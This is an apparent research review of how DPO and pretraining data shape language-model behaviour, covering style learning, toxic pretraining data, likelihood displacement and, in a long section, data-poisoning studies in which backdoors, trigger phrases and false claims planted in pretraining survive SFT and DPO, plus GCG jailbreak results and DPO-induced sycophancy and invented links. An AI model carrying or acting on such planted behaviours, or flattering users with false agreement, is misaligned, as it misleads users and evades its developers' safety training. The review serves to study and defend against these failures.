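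Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that couldn't change style features. The 2B model scored 60.1 on TruthfulQA, up from 56.1 with the unrestricted adapters, and the 9B model scored 62.8, up from 62.1. Changing style features may have kept the unrestricted adapters from learning something more useful, but ordinary SimPO training of the whole 2B model reached 61.4 without this restriction.

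*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) offers a simple model of why DPO would learn style at all. Suppose that a model's log-probability for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, apart from a constant for each prompt. The margin on a preference pair is then

m = β (θ − θ₀) · Δφ

where Δφ is the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' features, and θ and θ₀ are the feature weights in the trained and reference models. Every pair counts equally at the start, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to that feature's average difference. If the chosen answer is more accurate in 30% of pairs and less accurate in 10%, the average difference in accuracy is 0.2. If it has more formatting in 70% of pairs and less in 10%, the average difference in formatting is 0.6. The weight on formatting therefore grows three times as fast, even if no rater cared about formatting.

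Balancing the data so that the average difference in style is zero doesn't fully solve the problem. Yamamoto and Kawahara point out that some of the effect of content can still be attributed to style if the two are correlated. For example, answers with careful headings may also tend to be more accurate.

Delta-learning pairs, which make up about half of OLMo-3's Instruct preference data, are especially vulnerable because one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared such pairs with pairs from a pool of models and a judge, keeping the prompts and the difference in quality the same. Training on the delta-learning pairs increased the margin without a matching improvement in the answers, apparently because DPO learned to recognise which model had written each answer.

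### Finding and changing what the data teach

If the trouble lies in the preference data, a developer might be able to spot it before training. Bhalla and colleagues ran an SAE on the chosen and rejected answers in Dolci, OLMo-3's preference dataset, and grouped features that tended to activate together. They predicted that DPO would strengthen the groups more active in chosen answers. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data with DPO and compared its answers from before and after.

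Predictions for the dataset as a whole explained about 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, probably because some of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The narrower predictions still revealed that DPO made the model more likely to add links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive subjects, and to go along with speculative ideas about physics.

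Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop DPO from teaching an unwanted trait:

- **Data filtering** removes the examples or tokens that teach the trait.
- **Inoculation prompting** asks for the trait in the prompt during training and drops the request afterwards, so the model has less reason to adopt the trait in general.
- **Activation steering** adds the trait's direction to the activations during training, so the weights don't have to change to produce it.
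- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the trait from the reward.

Reward shaping has the clearest connection to the DPO loss. If s measures the trait in an answer, the new reward is r − λs, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Carrying this through the derivation of DPO gives the loss

−log σ(m + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Suppose s is 1 for an answer with bold text and 0 otherwise, and λ is 2.2. A pair in which only the chosen answer has bold text starts training with a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, because the bold text already accounts for most of the preference. If only the rejected answer has bold text, the pair starts with a weight of 0.9. *SparseRM* (2025) instead uses internal features between rounds of DPO, in a small reward model that filters a model's new answers.

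Reward shaping and removing individual tokens worked best against excessive formatting, bringing it back towards the SFT model's level with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. But targeting one habit, such as bold text, usually reduced others too, such as tables and emoji. SAE features were more selective than ordinary probes but had a smaller effect. In tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was also the most consistent way to make models refuse harmful requests more often without refusing harmless ones more often.

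Sycophancy was much harder to change. The SFT model was already highly sycophantic, and DPO made little difference on general sycophancy tests. The much larger rise in OLMo-3-7B may reflect differences in the model and the tests. Reward shaping only brought sycophancy back to about the SFT level, even when λ was large enough to reduce accuracy on other tasks. Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic answers in the preference data apart from the physics examples, so there was little signal to change. A developer who wants a model to stop agreeing with false claims may need to add preference pairs that target this behaviour, as Pandey did, or change the earlier training.

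### Components that still oppose the preferred answer

Even when DPO teaches the intended preference, parts of the network can still work against it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, studied questions where a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, and the preferred answer follows the document. They switched off the attention in each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers in turn and measured how this changed the preferred answer's lead in the model's token scores.

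Before DPO, on 283 of 300 questions, at least one layer raised the preferred answer's lead by more than 0.5 and another lowered it by more than 0.5. DPO changed the average effect of a layer by 1.00, and eight layers switched between raising and lowering the lead. After DPO, 11 layers still lowered the lead on average. The model's final answer therefore depended on a balance between opposing contributions, much as it did for toxicity.

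Zhang and colleagues shifted this balance without changing the model's weights. They trained small additions to the outputs of selected attention heads, using 256 to 16,384 parameters depending on the experiment. In Llama-3-8B, they added constant vectors while the model read the prompt, much like the single vectors that can imitate other kinds of fine-tuning. The share of answers containing the document's version rose from 59.4% to 82.5%, compared with 88.9% for a published DPO model. The share containing only that version rose from 3.7% to 64.7%, compared with 44.0% for the DPO model.

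The two approaches had different training data and computing budgets, so these figures don't show which is better. The result changed when Zhang and colleagues also applied the vectors while the model wrote its answer. In that case, 81.9% of answers still contained the document's version, but none contained only that version.

The small additions worked because the model could already find the answer in the document. They also trained it to follow the document over its own memory, so a model that does well on this task will repeat the mistake if the document names Sydney as Australia's capital.

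## Adding toxic forum text to pretraining

The results of DPO also depend on the base model, and therefore on its pretraining data. Developers usually remove toxic text from this data, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The resulting models were more toxic at first, but after DPO or steering they were less toxic than models trained without the posts.

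The idea of adding toxic text to pretraining came partly from the finding that DPO bypasses GPT-2's toxic neurons without removing them. If later training can't erase a model's concept of toxicity, learning a clearer concept during pretraining might at least make toxicity easier to suppress.

### Toxicity before and after treatment

Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters, from scratch on C4, a filtered collection of web text. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts in proportions from 0 to 25%, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models at each proportion, 12 in total, on 20 to 26 billion tokens each.

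The models continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which includes hostile statements about minorities, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to provoke abuse. Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores on both prompt sets and the loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means a worse language model.

| Treatment | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
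|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| SFT | 39.3 / 28.0 / 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |

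The DPO result is surprising because the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which covers general helpfulness and doesn't target toxicity. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO lowered the clean model's score by 1.5 points and the 10% model's score by 33 points, to less than half the clean model's final score. The 4chan posts helped SFT much less, making a difference of about two points on each test.

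Steering shifted the outputs of 30 attention heads away from toxicity. On ToxiGen, weak steering of the 10% model worked better than strong steering of the clean model, and did much less damage to the model's predictions. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage disappeared at higher strengths. Medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean one gave similar toxicity and loss, and DPO on the 10% model beat both. Strong steering of the 10% model gave the lowest toxicity but nearly doubled the model's perplexity.

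Steering helped most at 10% 4chan. With DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% (26.9) and the RealToxicityPrompts score was lowest at 10%. Both scores were higher at 20% (29.3 and 16.0), but still well below the clean model's. The exact peak is uncertain because each proportion had two runs, and it could differ for a larger model or a different corpus.

### Entanglement

Li and colleagues explain the benefit through superposition. When concepts have to share directions, they expect the rare ones to be the least separate. They define the entanglement of concept i as

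Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where vᵢ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way.

Suppose a model has two dimensions for three concepts: medicine at (0, 1), sport at (1, 0) and toxicity, which is rare in its data, at (0.6, 0.8). Toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, the larger of its dot products with medicine (0.8) and sport (0.6). Subtracting two units of the toxicity direction from an activation also lowers the medicine reading by 1.6 and the sport reading by 1.2.

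Now suppose that more toxic text moves toxicity to (1, 0) and sport to (0.28, 0.96). The entanglement of toxicity falls to 0.28. The same subtraction leaves the medicine reading unchanged and lowers the sport reading by only 0.56. Toxicity is therefore easier to control, but sport and medicine are harder to control separately because the entanglement between them is now 0.96.

To test whether frequency has this effect, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers on sequences from three artificial sources. The sources produced 12 distinct sequences, which had to fit into a residual stream of four numbers. In such a small space, at least one sequence must have an entanglement of

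√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

or more. In practice, the average for the common sequences was about 0.8. When one source was rare, its sequences were more entangled than this, and they approached the average as its share of the data grew. The experiment therefore supports the idea that rare concepts are at a disadvantage, but not that extra data makes a concept more separate than the rest.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides some independent support from real models. A model was more likely to represent a relation such as "capital of" linearly if related terms like "France" and "Paris" often appeared together in its pretraining data.

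### What the probes show

For Olmo-1B, Li and colleagues measured probe accuracy instead of entanglement. They trained a probe on each attention head to separate toxic ToxiGen texts from harmless ones, then compared a model pretrained without 4chan data to one pretrained with 25% 4chan data. Average accuracy was higher in the 25% model, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points. The 25% model also had more heads with highly accurate probes, which matters because steering uses only the best heads. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the best probe's direction, about 11 were toxic in the 25% model and about six in the model without 4chan data.

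These differences fit the explanation but don't establish it. An average gain of about one point seems small compared with the effect on DPO, although a few much better heads could matter more than the average. The confidence interval reflects variation between heads, not between training runs.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned a distinct forum style, which DPO could suppress as a whole, along with most of the abuse. 4chan posts differ from C4 in slang, layout and subject matter as well as toxicity. In ordinary web text, toxicity is less confined to one source. Adding the same amount of civil forum text to another model's pretraining data would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

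### General ability and hostile prompts

The 4chan posts had little effect on general ability. When Li and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20% 4chan data, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the benchmark is not very informative for models this weak. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%.

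They also attacked the clean and 10% models with GCG, an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the steered models is only 15 requests, which could be chance. Strong steering had also damaged the 10% model more, so some attacks on it may have failed because it wrote worse text. They didn't report this test for the DPO models.

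### Labelling and rewriting

Developers still routinely filter toxic text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content from the pretraining data. Developers can instead keep harmful text and mark it as harmful.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters on text with a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on how toxic a classifier judged it. They then generated text after the "good" marker. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Introducing the markers only for the last half or tenth of training worked less well. Filtering was the second-best method for reducing toxicity, but it weakened the models more than the markers did.

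In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared filtering out harmful text with several ways of rewriting it, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after safety training followed by fine-tuning on maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals.

| Pretraining data | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
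| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| … plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| … plus moral education | 20.0% |
| … plus tags on harmful text | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues that removing harmful text can backfire, but they got much better results from explaining and labelling it than from leaving it unchanged. The result in the last row also depends on a generation method that drops continuations the model associates with the harmfulness tag. Maini and colleagues did not test adding extra 4chan posts, so there is no direct comparison of the two approaches.

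*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same methods but started them at different points. The base model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models had seen only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining. Yet probes separated safe from harmful text best when the labelled and rewritten text was included from the start, so a clearer concept didn't automatically lead to safer behaviour. The clearer concept helped most when the generation method used the tag, just as Li and colleagues' steering used the toxicity direction.

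Adding other kinds of useful text also looks promising. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved behaviour more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes inserting regular reflections on safety into the pretraining text. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models went through the same SFT and DPO after different final stretches of pretraining. On one set of unsafe prompts, the measure of lost safety was 35.7 when the last 500 million tokens were safety text and 51.2 when they were web text.

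### When absence is safer

Filtering works much better when the aim is to keep a model from learning specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without text related to biological weapons. In one comparison, filtering lowered accuracy on questions about the subject from 43.6% to 33.9% (guessing gives 25%), while the MMLU score fell by only one point. The filtered models also resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

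O'Brien and colleagues suggest that exposure helps with propensities, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. Technical knowledge, by contrast, comes from a small set of documents that a developer can remove. To test this, they attacked the filtered and unfiltered models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered models were only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, but much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance.

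In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested the objection that a model might need to know a dangerous subject in order to refuse questions about it. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in, they removed individual medical tokens from the pretraining data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, then trained it to refuse medical questions. It refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Removing whole medical documents instead produced a much worse model, which refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

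Their explanation is that the first model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That doesn't work for toxicity, because an insult can be made entirely of ordinary words. Image generators have a similar problem. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), 13.8% of a model's outputs were unsafe even though four automated judges had rated all its training images safe, apparently because it could combine harmless elements into harmful pictures.

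Before DPO or steering, the model pretrained on 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. Adding toxic text therefore makes more sense for a company that always applies DPO or steering than for one that releases the base model, since anyone can use that model without either.

### Would the same work for false claims?

Li and colleagues tested only toxicity, so any conclusion about factual errors is an inference. Their result probably applies more to recognising falsehoods than to giving correct answers.

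A model may need to see some false statements to learn what distinguishes them from true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer on text that grouped true statements together and false statements together. The model first memorised individual facts and only later developed a direction that separated true from false. Adding false statements to pretraining data in recognisable groups might strengthen such a direction, which DPO or steering could then use.

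But training on a false claim also makes the model more likely to give that claim as an answer, whereas training on an insult needn't change its factual knowledge. If "Sydney is the capital of Australia" appears in ordinary encyclopaedic prose, nothing marks it as false, and repetition may strengthen the link between Australia and the wrong city. Krestnikov's small models likewise did not favour the truth when the errors in their data followed one consistent rule. Developers would therefore do better to label or correct false claims than to add them to pretraining unchanged, though an experiment would need to confirm this.

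## False claims planted in pretraining that survive DPO

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, put unmarked false claims into pretraining data and found that the models still favoured those claims after ordinary SFT and DPO. They were studying data poisoning, in which someone adds text to the training data to change a model's behaviour, but the result also matters for falsehoods that get into the data by accident.

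### The planted comparisons

The models followed the design of OLMo, a predecessor of OLMo-3, and came in five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were planted text at random positions.

Zhang and colleagues planted 50 factual comparisons and 50 product comparisons. The factual ones were all false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. The product ones favoured one of two competitors at random, such as HP over Epson for printers. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each comparison, each with one answer that agreed with the planted claim and one that contradicted it. Forty of the questions about each comparison went into the pretraining data as short dialogues with the agreeing answer, and the other ten were for testing.

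If the 100 comparisons shared the planted text equally, each had about a million tokens. At 100 tokens per dialogue, that is 10,000 dialogues per comparison, so each of the 40 questions would have appeared about 250 times. Most real misconceptions probably appear much less often in a dataset of the same size.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models with SFT and DPO, using OpenAssistant, an open collection of conversations, for helpfulness and Anthropic's preference data for safety. For each test question, they counted a success if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the other answer. They ran the same test on models trained without the planted text.

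Models pretrained on the planted text consistently favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both facts and products, and after both SFT and DPO. The increases were at most about 25 percentage points and showed no clear trend with model size. On the 500 factual test questions, an increase of 20 points would mean that the model favoured the false answer on 100 more questions.

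One of the planted claims was that California is larger than Texas. After SFT and DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model still answered that Texas was slightly smaller, giving areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. Texas is about 1.6 times as large as California. The false figures fit the planted claim, but the planted dialogues may have contained similar ones, so the model may not have made them up to support its answer.

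The test shows that the false claims survived, but not how much SFT and DPO weakened them. It records only which answer is more likely, so DPO could have reduced a false answer's odds from 10 to 1 down to 1.1 to 1 without changing the score. Zhang and colleagues also report no scores for the models before SFT, because the questions were designed for a model that could hold a conversation. They use "persistent" to mean only that a measurable difference from the clean models remained.

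The models were also weak for their size. They trained on about 5% of the text used in a full OLMo run, and the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained one. A model that knew more geography might have been harder to mislead. The test questions only reworded the planted comparisons, so the results don't show whether the false claim affected related answers, such as which state takes longer to drive across.

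### Why ordinary preference data left the claims in place

The most likely explanation is that few, if any, of the preference pairs concerned the planted claims. Training on a pair about writing a cover letter can change what the model says about Texas only indirectly, through the weights that produce both answers.

The optimal model's odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in reward between the answers. Suppose the reference model, after SFT, favours "California is larger" over "Texas is larger" by 3 to 1. If the reward reflects only helpfulness and safety, and the two answers are equally helpful and safe, then d is 0 and the optimal odds are still 3 to 1, whatever β is.

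In theory, preference pairs about the claim itself would correct it easily. To make the two answers equally likely, d has to be

β ln 3 ≈ 0.11

in favour of Texas at β = 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to raters who prefer the true answer only 53% of the time. With clearer labels, the true answer should end up well ahead. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train on such pairs, so whether DPO would have corrected the planted claims in practice is untested.

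General preference data can change behaviour that it doesn't target. When Li and colleagues added toxic forum posts to pretraining, DPO on general helpfulness pairs made the model much less toxic. This is probably because nearly all good answers are civil, so thousands of pairs on different subjects can push the model in the same direction. The relative size of two American states has no such connection to the quality of other answers. Training on factual pairs about other subjects might not help much either, since Yuan and colleagues found that DPO on biographies transferred unevenly to other kinds of question.

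### Unsafe behaviour in the same study

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make models comply with harmful requests whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. After SFT and DPO, these models were not measurably less safe than the clean ones. This seems to support the explanation based on coverage. The harmful requests in the planted text came from the same Anthropic dataset as the safety training, so the preference pairs covered the same kind of request.

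Zhang and colleagues initially concluded that safety training had overwritten the unsafe behaviour, but later withdrew this explanation. The models had not reliably learned to answer harmful requests coherently even before safety training. The phrase also still affected the models after DPO, often making them write nonsense. The experiment therefore can't show that DPO removed the behaviour.

Two simpler behaviours, producing gibberish and repeating the prompt, did survive SFT and DPO. They too depended on a special phrase. Ordinary preference pairs would almost never contain that phrase, so DPO would rarely have penalised the models' responses to it.

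### Later attempts to remove planted behaviour

Training that directly contradicts a planted behaviour has been more effective. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch from English to German in certain contexts, then fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model that had learned to switch when its pretraining was resumed, 2,000 such examples almost eliminated the behaviour. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned it during fine-tuning, about 100 examples reduced the switching to fewer than 30% of the relevant prompts.

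This experiment used SFT rather than DPO, and it involved a language habit, which is very different from a false belief. Souly and colleagues also say they did not assess whether planted behaviour survives realistic safety training, and they call earlier evidence on the question inconclusive.

Another of their experiments shows that later training can remove a planted behaviour without contradicting it. They planted unsafe behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the start of fine-tuning, then continued with only harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the behaviour had almost disappeared, although none of the later examples dealt with harmful requests. Enough unrelated training can apparently make a model lose something it learned recently.

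In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of DPO itself removing planted behaviour. They used SFT to plant unsafe behaviour in Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Altering 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the SFT data (2%) was enough to make the models comply with over 90% of the relevant harmful requests. They then ran DPO on unaltered pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which cover the same kind of request.

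With 0.5% of the refusals altered, or about 22 examples, the compliance rate after DPO was near zero in all four models. In the smallest model, it was zero even with 4% altered.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that DPO deactivated the behaviour without eliminating it, because the behaviour came back when they included some bad preference pairs. But those pairs were part of the DPO stage itself, so this doesn't test whether the behaviour was still present after clean DPO. When they ran clean DPO first and used bad data only in a later reinforcement learning stage, the behaviour mostly did not return. Their results therefore only weakly support the idea that it was dormant.

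In the most recent study, DPO left a planted harmful behaviour almost unchanged. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted the behaviour in 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens, then ran clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The DPO pairs came from Anthropic's safety data and were unrelated to the behaviour. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the behaviour appeared on 92.0% of the relevant prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

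These figures count a prompt if the behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts. If the behaviour were equally likely on every prompt, a rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92% figure. The behaviour may therefore have been much less frequent in ordinary use than the percentages suggest.

Hu and colleagues also found that planted text lasted better when it stated something as fact than when it gave example dialogues. They suggest that clean training can easily replace a pattern of response but may never correct the underlying belief. If so, the comparison experiment, which used dialogues, may underestimate how well ordinary falsehoods survive, because web pages usually just state their claims. Slocum and colleagues also had success with documents that took a false fact for granted. However, Hu and colleagues measured an action and did not test false claims about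 the world.

### Stage, amount and coverage

The table compares the main experiments. "Coverage" means whether the later training included examples that bore on the planted claim or behaviour.

| What was planted | Stage | Later training | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False comparisons | Pretraining | SFT and DPO | Little or none | Still measurable |
| Harmful action | Pretraining | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | None | Almost unchanged from SFT onwards |
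| Switching to German (Pythia) | Resumed pretraining | SFT on 2,000 contrary examples | Direct | Near zero |
| Unsafe answers (Llama-3.1) | Fine-tuning | SFT on 100,000 harmless examples | None | Near zero |
| Unsafe answers (Llama-3 and Qwen3) | SFT | DPO on safety pairs | Same kind of request | Near zero |

Whether the later training addressed a claim or behaviour explains most of the pattern. Those that survived were unrelated to the later training, and two of the three that disappeared met training that opposed them. The third, an unsafe behaviour in Llama-3.1, disappeared after long training on other things. The stage at which the model learned it may have mattered more in that case, since the model had learned it only shortly before, from a small number of examples.

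Learning a behaviour in pretraining doesn't seem to make it impossible to remove, since only 2,000 examples were enough to remove Pythia's German habit. But that habit came from a short period of resumed pretraining, whereas the false comparisons appeared throughout a full training run.

Comparing 0.1% of pretraining with 0.5% of the refusal examples would be misleading, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The first is 100 million tokens and the second is about 22 short answers. The planted false comparisons may have survived partly because the models saw them many more times.

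None of these studies varied the stage, amount and coverage separately. A better experiment would start with the models that learned the false comparisons and run DPO on pairs that correct 25 of the 50 false factual comparisons. Control models would get the same number of pairs on unrelated subjects. If the corrected models repeated those 25 claims much less often than the control models did, lack of coverage would be a good explanation for the claims' survival. The other 25 would show whether correcting some false claims makes a model less likely to repeat others.

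Even if direct correction works, a developer has to know which claims need correcting. Tian and colleagues' confidence score would probably miss a claim that appeared 10,000 times in the pretraining data, and their Wikipedia score would catch it only if the developer thought to ask about the subject.

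## When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Even training on a preference pair that directly corrects a false claim may not make the correct answer more likely, because the DPO loss depends only on the odds between the two answers. The table shows two possible results of training the earlier reference model, which favours "Sydney" over "Canberra", at β = 0.1.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Other answers | Odds of Canberra to Sydney | DPO loss |
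|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Result A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.564 |
| Result B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 8 | 0.564 |

The margin is 0.1 × ln 16, or about 0.277, in both results. But in result B, "Canberra" has lost nearly three quarters of its probability, and other answers, which no rater compared, now have 91% of the total probability.

Several teams noticed that chosen answers can lose probability during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) later named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers even though the loss has also fallen. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

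### Training on a single word

Earlier explanations for displacement were limited model capacity, interference between many training pairs, and the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that it can occur without any of these. They trained three models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers, for 100 steps per prompt. Each prompt contained a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asked whether the model would say it. They tried ten prompts for each pair of answers.

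| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen word | Similar words that gained | Different words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of Yes | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of No | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of Yes | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No | yes, Yeah |
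| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The variants are separate tokens for the same word, such as "yes" without a capital or with a space in front. When the two training words had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to these variants, which is harmless. When the words had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite.

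These figures look worse than they are, because each is the largest fall between any two training steps, and the chosen word had often risen first. In OLMo-1B, training on "No" over "Never" raised "Yes" by 0.40 on average after five steps, in all eight runs with a stable loss, but after 25 steps a variant of "no" had gained 0.90. In Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the opposite words were among the words that gained most in only one or two runs each, and at step 100 the chosen words "No" and "Sure" were more than 0.8 above their starting points. So the shift to an opposite meaning was mostly brief. It could still matter in ordinary training, which usually stops after one pass through the data.

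### Training a model to refuse

The damage was more lasting when Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them.

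After one pass of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on these requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. Before training, Llama had twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email afterwards.

In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the training was like teaching the model to prefer "No" to "Never". Making one polite refusal less likely apparently made the others less likely too, including the preferred one, which left more probability for compliance.

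One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, but so did training only on pairs of compliant answers. If displacement just moved probability away from whatever two similar answers have in common, pairs of compliant answers should have made the models refuse more. Some of the drop in refusals may have come from rewarding compliant answers, or from fine-tuning too aggressively, since the learning rate was the highest of five candidates that kept training stable.

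### How the two gradients interact

Displacement becomes less mysterious when we look at what one training step does to each answer separately. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked this out. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. For a small step,

Δ log π(y⁺|x) ≈ C (|g⁺|² − g⁺ · g⁻)

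Δ log π(y⁻|x) ≈ C (g⁺ · g⁻ − |g⁻|²)

where C is the step size times β times the pair's weight, σ(−m). The dot product g⁺ · g⁻ appears in both lines, so each answer's change depends on the other answer's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

Suppose the model has only two weights and g⁺ = (1, 2). The table compares two rejected answers whose gradients have the same length but different directions.

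| g⁻ | g⁺ · g⁻ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −2) | −1 | +6C | −14C | +20C |
| (2, 3) | 8 | −3C | −5C | +2C |

The log-odds always increase, because their change is C|g⁺ − g⁻|². But when the gradients point in nearly the same direction and the rejected answer's gradient, g⁻, is longer, both answers become less likely. Yuan and colleagues found that g⁻ is often longer. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarise posts, DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected summaries.

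If g⁺ is the longer gradient, both answers can become more likely instead. That is a problem when the main aim is to stop the model from giving the rejected answer, such as instructions for making a weapon.

### Similar hidden states and the CHES score

Razin and colleagues investigated which pairs produce such gradients using a simplified model in which training can move the final hidden states and the output vectors freely. For one-word answers, training again pushes the hidden state along v = e(y⁺) − e(y⁻). This changes the score of any other word z in proportion to e(z) · v, so the word whose output vector has the largest dot product with v gains the most.

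If the two words are similar, subtracting one output vector from the other removes most of what they share. Suppose the output vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the one for "No" gives v = (1, 1), whose dot products with the three vectors are 0, −2 and 2. If each word starts with a probability of one third, adding v to the hidden state once raises the odds of "No" to "Never" from 1 to 7.4. But the probability of "No" falls to 0.12, because the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.87. In the real models, the part of v at right angles to the chosen word's vector was longer than the part along it for all six combinations in the earlier table.

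In longer answers, the hidden states at every token matter. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The analysis produces a weighted sum of dot products between these hidden states. About 69% or more of the weights were positive on average, so Razin and colleagues set them all to 1. This gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

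CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

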